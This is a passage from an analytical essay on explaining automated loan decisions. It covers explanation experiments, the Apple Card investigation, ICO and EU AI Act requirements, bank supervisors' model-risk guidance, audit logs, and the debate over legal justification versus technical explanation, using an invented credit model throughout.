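The most consistent finding is that people's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they can do. Ratings and ability differed in all the experiments on attributions, admissions, credit and health, though not always in the same direction. Two separate groups of researchers also found evidence that seeing a model's workings doesn't help people correct its mistakes.

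Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people benefit from seeing how an algorithm works, in large part because they measured different things. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study understood the admissions algorithm better after seeing how it worked. In the FCA study, participants who saw the features were better at identifying which one mattered most but worse at noticing that the algorithm had overlooked something. Both studies are consistent with people learning what an explanation contains and paying less attention to what it leaves out.

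The size of these effects among real applicants is less certain. The credit, health and preference experiments all recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants in the health experiment spent an average of 13 minutes reading four explanations and answering all the questions. In the preference survey, Ahn and Alikhani discarded 141 of 839 participants for skipping questions or leaving the default answers in place. The FCA paid participants for correct answers, which gave them a reason to concentrate, but their answers did not affect whether they got a loan.

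Real applicants would probably do better in some ways, because they have a strong motive to read the letter and know things about themselves that an invented profile can't include. The applicant who closed two accounts last spring may immediately notice the figure of five.

In other ways, the experiments make the task too easy. Belton and colleagues told participants to expect mistakes, placed the applicant's correct data next to the explanation, and asked for a verdict each time. Three of the four refusals were wrong, presumably far more than in ordinary lending. A real refusal letter comes without a warning to expect mistakes or a request for a verdict, and the applicant may not remember how many accounts they have. The detection rate of 92% or more is therefore probably too high for people who receive one letter and must decide whether to check it.

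Lenders could get better evidence by testing their letters on their own customers. The FCA's rules already require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications support good outcomes for consumers. A lender could ask customers whether someone with the same figures but three accounts would have got the loan, and which entries in the letter they had checked against their own records. It would learn more from these questions than from asking "Was this letter clear?", which would mostly measure how customers feel about the letter.

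## What staff, managers and supervisors need to understand

An applicant who can't understand a refusal letter may well phone the lender. The employee who answers has to explain the decision to the applicant, recognise when it may be wrong and refer it for review if so. A manager needs to know what the system is for, where it fails and who is responsible for it. A supervisor must be able to test the lender's claims about it. They all need more information than the applicant's letter contains, but most of them don't need to know the system's formula.

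### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple advertised the card as its own creation and not a bank's, but Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions and ran customer service. The entrepreneur suspected that an algorithm was discriminating by sex, and he reported that a customer service agent could explain neither the algorithm nor the difference in limits.

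For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method, to compare women and men whose credit characteristics were otherwise equivalent. The two groups had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could identify the factors, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

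The bank could produce reasons that its agent on the phone couldn't give. Many complainants believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. An agent could not have read out a husband's file to his wife, but could have told her, "We found one credit card and no mortgage in your name." That would have given her something to check or dispute.

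The agent also had nowhere useful to send the complaint, because customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. Within days of the tweets, the bank reviewed the files of the entrepreneur and an Apple co-founder with a similar complaint, raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', and dropped the waiting period. The regulator concluded that the bank could have reviewed such cases sooner. It criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, although it said the law required lenders to explain only refusals, not the size of a credit limit.

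The investigation shows how a supervisor can test a lender's claims and what such a test can miss. Comparing people with equivalent credit histories can't reveal whether those histories reflect past discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate such discrimination.

In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs started a programme that resembles the binding promise Wachter and colleagues had proposed. They gave some refused applicants steps to follow, such as reducing their card debt, and promised to approve those who completed them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

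### Six types of explanation

The UK guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote with the Alan Turing Institute distinguishes six types of explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter of that guidance, also separates *process-based* explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governs its system, from *outcome-based* ones, which cover a particular decision. It names staff and auditors as audiences alongside the people affected, but leaves organisations to work out what each audience needs. For the invented loan model, they could do it like this:

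| Type | Employee who takes the call | Manager | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The recent move and the five accounts counted only together | Why the lender has the joint penalty | Whether the reasons in the letters match the model |
| Responsibility | Who can review the refusal | Who answers for the formula, the cut-off and the data | Whether those people have real authority |
| Data | Which entries the lender used, and their sources | How often credit files are out of date | Whether past borrowers resemble present applicants |
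| Fairness | Where to send a complaint about discrimination | Which groups the penalty affects most | Outcomes by group, and tests that change only a person's sex |
| Safety and performance | Known faults, such as closed accounts that stay on file | Error rates, and when to stop using the model | Test results that the supervisor can reproduce |
| Impact | What the caller can do next | What refusals do to customers | Whether the lender tracks the harm |

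The employee mostly needs outcome-based explanations, and the manager mostly needs process-based ones. A supervisor needs both, and a way to check them. For example, the ICO suggests testing whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would get the same decision. That test would have shown that the lender took 15 points off every woman's score.

The employee would be better off with a screen that shows the applicant's four entries, the rule in words, and a button that runs the model with a changed entry. Presenting the table of SHAP values as a rationale would be a mistake, since even data scientists misread such figures.

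The employee also needs to know when to stop explaining and refer the caller to a reviewer. This applies when a caller disputes an entry, alleges discrimination or has received a reason that doesn't match the file. Disputes about data deserve particular attention. The Apple Card investigators cite a 2013 finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

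Training staff matters as much as designing the screen they use. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* warns that, without proper support, staff who use a system may lack the skills to explain its decisions accurately. It gives senior management overall responsibility for ensuring that the organisation can explain the system to the people affected.

### What the 2026 draft asks of reviewers

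The ICO is replacing some of its guidance. *What explaining AI means for your organisation*, the part of its 2020 guidance written for executives, is marked as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. In March 2026 the ICO published a new draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, about significant decisions made with no meaningful human involvement. A code of practice that is binding in effect will follow. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, courts will have to take the code into account, but it is unlikely to come into force before 2027.

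The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the draft's chapter on safeguards, requires organisations to give information about the particular decision, not simply repeat a privacy notice. For a loan, that might mean the data, the period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The chapter is not organised around the six types, but these items cover most of the rationale and data explanations. The organisation must also explain the decision's actual impact and how to challenge it, which covers much of the impact and responsibility types.

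Fairness and performance appear mainly in the requirements for the organisation's own reviewers, who should understand the system's limitations and its risks, including bias. This is sensible, because applicants can do little with an error rate, but reviewers who don't know the system's usual errors are likely to miss them.

The ICO also wants reviewers to have the authority to change the decision, access to all the relevant data and a duty to consider new evidence from the applicant. A reviewer who sees only the score can only confirm that 36 is below 50. A reviewer who also has the credit file and the applicant's letters from two banks confirming the closed accounts can correct the number of accounts to 3 and approve the loan.

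Managers should look at how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret because it may mean that the decisions are good, that reviewers approve whatever they see, or that applicants never learned they had good grounds for complaint.

### Professional users under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, from the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. A lender that builds its own scoring system is both. For high-risk systems, three articles set out what professional users should be able to know and do:

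- Article 13 obliges the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
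- Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial law. For credit scoring, all these duties apply from 2 December 2027, after the postponement described earlier.

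The three articles focus on what the system can do, where it fails and how to intervene, and none requires an overseer to follow the whole calculation. That is realistic for a large model. But Article 13 requires technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable". A lender could therefore receive instructions with good accuracy figures but little help in explaining a refusal, and still owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86.

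### What bank supervisors accept

Bank supervisors have long worried about models that banks don't understand, because a bank that misjudges its risks can fail. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reviewed the guidance on *model risk management*, which is how banks control the risks of relying on models. Only a few national authorities had issued any, including those of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US.

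Most of this guidance does not mention explainability, but much of it is hard to follow when a model cannot be explained. Boards often have to understand models well enough to challenge them, and people independent of the developers must judge whether a model is sound. Under US guidance, staff should be able to question a model's assumptions when its output makes no sense. Supervisors also demand more for riskier models, and a lack of explainability can itself raise a model's risk rating. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the strictest requirements therefore tend to apply to the models for which they are hardest to meet.

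Their suggested way out begins with asking developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model performs unambiguously and significantly better, a supervisor could allow it even though it doesn't fully meet the bank's standard of explainability. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards such as:

- frequent tests of whether results stay stable, including tests by outsiders
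- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
- "circuit breakers", which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to abandon the model quickly if it performs badly

They are more cautious about models that calculate *regulatory capital*, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. A supervisor might allow complex models of this kind only for some types of lending, or limit how far they can reduce the required capital. These are the researchers' proposals, not the bank's official policy.

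The argument for such waivers is that a ban would deprive banks of better tools for managing risk. However, a supervisor would have to ask which tasks the model does better. A model such as TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers well but underestimated default rates, so a waiver might be justified for using it to choose borrowers but not to calculate capital.

The safeguards also protect the bank better than they protect the applicant. The loan formula would pass a stability test because it gives the same person a score of 36 every time, even if the joint penalty were useless. A circuit breaker would not react to one refusal caused by two closed accounts. A waiver from a bank supervisor would not release the lender from its duty to give the applicant reasons. The proposal is therefore more convincing for estimating losses across thousands of loans than for deciding whether to approve a particular loan.

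In guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests a stricter alternative, which is that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. Insurers could also use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. Supervisors who accept more complex models will need training themselves.

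### One decision, several firms

The organisation that owes the explanation may not have the evidence for it. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that a decision often comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people under the control of different organisations. Suppose the lender in the running example buys its data from a credit bureau and its scores from a software company:

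| Firm | What it knows | What it cannot tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Which banks reported the five accounts | Whether the number of accounts mattered |
| Software company | The formula, including the joint penalty | What cut-off the lender uses |
| Lender | The score of 36 and the cut-off of 50 | Why the score was 36 |

Even if each firm answers honestly, the applicant may still not get a reason, much as in the Austrian energy contract case. But the ICO gives an organisation that outsources development primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. Mondaq adds that buying a tool doesn't transfer responsibility for the decision to the vendor, and that many supply contracts still lack terms on matters such as model updates. In the ICO's research on recruitment, several employers did not realise, or did not acknowledge, that their tools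 were making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

The problem is common in finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other firms had supplied the models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that supervisors respond quite differently. US guidance lets banks rely more on comparing the model with others and on varying its inputs to see how its output changes. Japanese guidance accepts checks based on the best available information. Guidance in the United Arab Emirates treats a bought-in model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

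The US approach would work for the small loan model, because the lender could discover the joint penalty by changing the applicant's entries one at a time. To run these tests, the lender needs a contract that gives it access to the version of the model that made the decision. It should also ask for notice of updates, or it may explain a March refusal using a model that the vendor introduced in June.

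### Documents in place of the inner workings

When nobody can follow a model's calculation, the organisation can still document how the model was built and how it behaves. A *model card* is a short document that describes a model's intended use, training data, limitations and performance, ideally with performance reported separately for different groups of people. Test results provide the evidence for the card's claims. Logs record what happened when the system ran.

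These documents may be more useful to a manager than the calculation. A card for the loan model might state that the developers had few self-employed borrowers in their data, which the manager couldn't learn from the formula. A supervisor can use test results in the same way if they can rerun some of the tests instead of having to trust the lender's figures.

The main objection is that such documents describe the system in general. If a card reports that the model puts 76 of every 100 pairs of borrowers in the right order, an applicant still can't tell whether the model made a mistake about them. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual. A lender might also dismiss a specific complaint by replying that its model has passed all its fairness tests.

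Logs can meet part of this objection, because they concern the case at hand. But Piernot notes that companies often record only the inputs and outputs of an AI service, leaving out the model version, settings, thresholds and any later processing that shaped the result. With those details, the lender could rerun the applicant's case and test which changes would have reversed the refusal, rather than knowing only that the score was 36, with no way to find out why. The ICO draft recommends systems that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each one.

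General descriptions are even less adequate for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and may use different sources each time. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO has questioned whether it is enough to explain such a process only before it starts. A lender that used an agent to gather information about applicants would need to record which sources the agent consulted in each case.

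Even a complete log records only what the system received. To find out that two of the five accounts no longer exist, someone has to ask the applicant or the banks.

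## Knowing why a decision was made and judging whether it was right

Suppose the lender does ask, and the banks confirm that the applicant has five accounts. The data are right, the program ran correctly, and the refusal letter accurately describes the calculation. The applicant may still think it unfair to refuse people loans because they have moved house and have several accounts. To show that it is unfair, they need to know more than how the lender reached its decision.

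### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

The usual case for a right to an explanation runs roughly like this:

1. People are entitled to contest automated decisions about them.
2. They can't contest a decision effectively without knowing its grounds.
3. An account of how the model reached the decision tells them its grounds.
4. So organisations owe them such an account.

The Court of Justice reasoned in much this way in CK's case. The problem is in step 3, where "grounds" can mean either the facts and rules that produced a decision or the reasons that make it a good one. An explanation of the model gives the facts and rules, but usually not the reasons.

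An applicant can judge some refusals from the facts and rules alone. If their file wrongly lists five accounts, the explanation "we deducted 20 points because of your recent move and your five accounts" shows them which fact to dispute.

Now suppose the applicant does have five accounts, but the joint penalty is unfair because recent movers with several accounts repay as reliably as everyone else. The same sentence is just as faithful, but the applicant learns from it only that the penalty exists and that the lender applied it. The applicant needs to know this to object to the rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is bad, and the lender can reply that it followed the rule correctly.

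Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, noticed the same gap in Wachter and colleagues' case for counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues' only example of a counterfactual helping someone contest a decision involves inaccurate or missing data. Selbst and Barocas also object that telling people what to change takes the rule for granted and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects. For example, an applicant might adapt to the joint penalty by closing two accounts on the lender's advice, without anyone asking whether the lender should apply that penalty.

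This matters for the whole field because, as Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether automated decisions are justified.

### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. One is that a model can be *inscrutable*, meaning its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice. Models are easier to follow if they have few inputs and the output changes steadily with each one, always in the same direction and without jumps. The loan score jumps by 20 points when this applicant's stay reaches 12 months, but the formula is short enough to follow anyway.

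A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see the relationship it relies on but can't tell a sensible story about why that relationship holds. The article cites a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could write a one-line hiring rule based on this, and a rejected candidate would understand the rule but not why the choice of browser should matter.

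If a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules, but if it is nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas argue that American credit law, the GDPR and the technical methods all deal almost entirely with inscrutability, and leave people to judge the rules by intuition.

Intuition works well in clear cases, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. But Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had found a link with skin cancer instead. Doctors could not have dismissed that link as an error in the data, and they would have had no medical explanation for it either.

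People are also good at finding stories to explain whatever they are shown. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, described an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The story would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped, and when Selbst and Barocas wrote about this example, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

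The joint penalty has the same weakness. Someone who moves and opens several accounts might be planning to borrow heavily and disappear, or might have taken a job in a new city and needed a local bank account and a card for the furniture shop. Both explanations fit the rule, but neither is evidence of whether people who move and open several accounts repay their loans.

Lawyers have proposed default rules for statistical relationships that nobody can explain. Selbst and Barocas discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Pauline Kim to make relying on such a relationship unlawful if it also puts a protected group at a disadvantage. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects people by musical taste, which is correlated with both job performance and membership of a protected group. They would presume that musical taste is a proxy for group membership unless the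 employer shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that a strange rule is not necessarily a bad one, because some unknown but legitimate characteristic might explain both the taste and the performance.

They are right about that, but Grimmelmann and Westreich's presumption still has a practical advantage in lending, because it makes the party with the repayment records produce the evidence. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much either, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange as the correlations.

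Selbst and Barocas would rather have organisations document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. For the loan model, a record might show that the developers also tested thresholds of 6 and 24 months and found that 12 months predicted default best. Or it might show that a manager chose 20 points because it was a round number. The applicant could not learn either of these things from the formula. Documentation shows how much care the developers took, but careful developers can still produce an unfair rule.

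### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they formally satisfy transparency rules without helping consumers. Using credit scoring as an example, Górski proposes that lenders owe applicants a legal justification.

The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is the case they can make for it. People expect a judgment to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to describe which of the judge's neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. Górski compares a lender that uses a credit score to a Polish court that consults an expert. The court may nearly always agree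 with the expert, but it can't justify its judgment merely by stating that an expert has decided.

As a guide to what a justification should contain, Górski cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. For the invented lender, they might lead to something like this:

| What the guidelines ask for | What the lender might write |
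|---|---|
| The categories of data | "We used your income, debts, time at your address and number of accounts." |
| Why these data are pertinent | "Among our past borrowers, recent movers with four or more accounts missed payments twice as often as others with similar incomes and debts." |
| How the organisation built the profile, including any statistics | "We compared 20,000 loans from the past five years." |
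| Why the profile is relevant to the decision | "The score helps us estimate whether you can repay, which we have to assess before lending." |
| How the organisation used it for this person | "We deducted 20 points, which left you with 36. We lend from 50." |

The second and third rows let the applicant ask to see the comparison, or point out that the loans date from before a change in the rental market. A lender that has no such figures will have trouble filling in those rows, and a supervisor should want to know that.

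A justification also connects the decision to the law. Górski quotes Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", to the extent necessary and proportionate. The applicant could argue that time at an address isn't a financial or economic circumstance. No attribution or counterfactual contains that argument, but the applicant needs an accurate explanation to know that the lender used the address.

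Górski's evidence against technical explanations comes largely from lawyers, who did not know what to make of texts in which a program had highlighted the most influential passages. This evidence has little bearing on a short letter in ordinary language. "Regulatory fiction" fairly describes KSV1870's list of variables that might have a positive, negative or neutral effect, but it is much less fair to a letter that names the 12-month threshold and the four accounts, even though such a letter contains no legal reasoning. Górski also says that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to consumers. If a lender left out all numbers for this reason, it would remove the threshold, which the applicant needs in order to reapply.

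In Górski's view, EU law should already be read as requiring a justification, and Berlin's data protection authority was the first to demand one for automated decisions. The Court of Justice did not clearly require one in CK's case.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, and describes rights to an explanation as a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined what European law requires of explanation methods in several areas, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors and others who act for someone else. They concluded that each area needs different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, most notably correctness and estimates of confidence in an explanation. A lender that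 switches to legal language still faces this problem, because it has to know which facts led to a refusal before it can justify relying on them.

### What lenders owe applicants

*The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. People need this ability before a decision, to plan, and afterwards, to hold the institution to account. Someone who knew about the joint penalty might apply for the loan before moving. After a refusal, they need to know what happened and what is supposed to make the rule reasonable. Vredenburgh therefore asks for explanations of a rule's purpose as well as its application.

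On this view, the Austrian Supreme Administrative Court's ruling does not protect people's interest in planning. But the argument is limited, because explanations are most useful to people who already have the time, confidence and, often, money that self-advocacy requires. An applicant who works two jobs may fully understand the penalty but never write the complaint.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl look at what the lender does before it sends any letter. They argue that decision-makers have *duties of consideration*, which concern how they treat the evidence about a person and how they act on it, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. A lender that refuses someone because of a black-box score may be unable to tell whether the score reflects anything that ought to count. If so, it has not properly considered the applicant,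 even if the refusal was correct.

A better letter can't fix that failure, so this argument goes further than Vredenburgh's. A lender could reply that it has excellent evidence that its scores predict repayment, and that applicants fare better with an accurate score than with a careless clerk. That reply has some force if those are the only two options, but less if an interpretable model would have predicted repayment about as well, because the lender could then have had accurate scores and also known what it was relying on.

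### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard

In a 2019 article, Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms often hold them to a standard that people could not meet. Human decision-making is opaque too, and people justify what they do by citing beliefs and aims, not the workings of their brains. For example, a bank manager who says "you've only just moved, and you have a lot of accounts" has given a reason, and nobody expects a neurological explanation as well. Zerilli and colleagues would therefore prefer to explain algorithmic decisions in similar terms rather than by describing a system's internal structure.

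Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Lending gives at least two reasons to agree. A bank manager with a foolish prejudice against recent movers affects one branch, while a model with the same rule affects every applicant, and none of them can get a different decision from a manager at another branch. Also, when a manager gives a reason, listeners can assume a good deal of shared common sense. That assumption is unsafe for a model, as the classifier that used snow to recognise wolves shows.

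The comparison with human decision-makers supports leaving the internal workings out of the applicant's letter, but not keeping them from an auditor. Nobody can read a prejudiced manager's mind, but that is no reason not to read a lender's formula when doing so could reveal a hidden penalty for women.

### Justification as rationalisation

If a justification does not have to describe how the decision was made, a lender could write one afterwards to suit any decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an Indian bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees. India's central bank requires lenders to state the main reason or reasons for a rejection in writing, and such a bank might send a sentence that a loan officer wrote after the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output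 of technical methods, but describes the results as only "seemingly convincing". The proposed safeguard, a layer of logical rules written by experts, is still a plan for future research.

The lender could easily justify refusing the woman who lost 15 points for her sex. It could write that the law requires it to assess whether she can repay, that people with higher incomes miss fewer payments, and that her income of 36,000 euros is too low. The letter would contain facts, a legal provision and a logical argument, but it would hide that the refusal was illegal.

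The distinction between discovery and justification works best where a justification can be assessed without knowing how the conclusion was reached. A mathematical proof is valid even if the idea came to the mathematician in a dream. A loan refusal is different because its cause can make it unlawful, even if another lender might have had good grounds for refusing the same applicant. According to Górski, American courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk tool where there was a separate rationale for the decision. That is reassuring only if the judge would have reached the same decision without the tool's score.

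A lender's justification should therefore rely only on factors that affected the outcome and follow principles that the lender applies to everyone. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that even highly principled justifications are not enough if the principles don't fit together, and warns against an AI that in effect tells people, "If you don't like my principles, I have others." The lender tells the woman that her income of 36,000 euros is too low, yet it approves a man with the same income, debts, address history and accounts. Each letter looks reasonable by itself, so only someone who sees both files can catch the inconsistency.

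### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Even a lender that explains a decision accurately has choices about which explanation to give. The legal scholars whom State and colleagues consulted about a credit case suggested that the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it might have different interests. Bordt and colleagues made this their main argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They argue that most situations in which people demand explanations are *adversarial*, meaning that the two sides' interests conflict. Post-hoc methods are ambiguous enough for the company to choose the explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods can't achieve the goals of transparency laws, and that lawmakers could often achieve those goals better by other means.

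In the loan model, three reasonable baselines gave three different main reasons for one refusal, which supports the point about ambiguity. A lender that expects a lawsuit has a motive to pick a misleading baseline, while an engineer looking for a fault in their own model does not. A regulator could limit the lender's choice by setting the method and the reference person in advance, although the lender would still design the model.

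Bordt and colleagues' conclusion seems too broad when the problem is an error in the data. A lender that turns away a good customer because of two closed accounts loses business, so it has its own reason to help the applicant find the mistake. Their argument is much stronger when the joint penalty is in dispute, because an admission could expose the lender to claims from everyone it refused under the same rule.

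### What other checks can establish

The belief that explanations make decisions fairer has less support than its popularity suggests. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2023) cites a review of more than 100 publications on what explainable AI should achieve, fairness included, which found that only some of them backed their claims with empirical evidence. Other kinds of check can find faults that a refusal letter can't:

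| Check | Accounts wrongly listed as 5 | Unfair joint penalty | Hidden deduction for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual explanation | Can expose it, if the applicant checks | Shows that the penalty exists | Can easily miss it |
| Review by a person | Can correct it | Can make an exception for one applicant | Unlikely to find it in a single file |
| Testing across groups | Will miss a single error | Can show whether the penalty predicts default and whom it affects | Can reveal the gap |
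| Independent audit | Can measure how often files are wrong | Can check the lender's evidence for the penalty | Can find it by changing only the sex in a file |

A human reviewer can consider facts the model doesn't use. Perhaps the applicant's employer moved them to another city, where they opened two accounts to pay rent and bills. The reviewer can approve the loan for that reason, but the next applicant in the same situation will still lose 20 points. Reviewers may also defer to the system. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which officials relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so", and the assessments contributed to discrimination against families.

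Testing across groups can provide the evidence missing from the dispute about the joint penalty. Suppose 500 past borrowers scored between 50 and 59 after the penalty, and 5,000 others scored in that range without it. If 20 points is the right deduction, the two groups should default at about the same rate. If 10 of the 500 defaulted (2%) and 300 of the 5,000 did (6%), the deduction is too large for these borrowers.

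The test doesn't cover applicants like the one who was refused. All 500 would have scored at least 70 without the penalty, but the refused applicant would have scored 56. The lender has no repayment records for applicants like this one because it refuses them, though it could approve some as an experiment to find out whether they repay.

The same records can show whom the penalty affects. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 foreign-born applicants are refused a loan because of the penalty, but only 40 of every 1,000 others are. Nobody could have discovered that difference from one letter, however accurate, and the lender then has to justify it. Statistics can't settle whether the justification is good enough. Even if recent movers with several accounts did default more often, people could reasonably disagree about whether a lender should count a move against someone who had to move for work.

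An independent audit matters most when the lender has reasons to prefer one answer. A lender that runs its own tests can choose the groups, the period and the measure of fairness, much as it can choose a baseline for SHAP. An auditor with access to the model and the records can make different choices and check whether the result holds.

Audits and group tests, however, happen only if somebody decides to carry them out. A supervisor who examines a few lenders a year may never look at the joint penalty unless applicants complain about it, which they can do only if their letters mention it.
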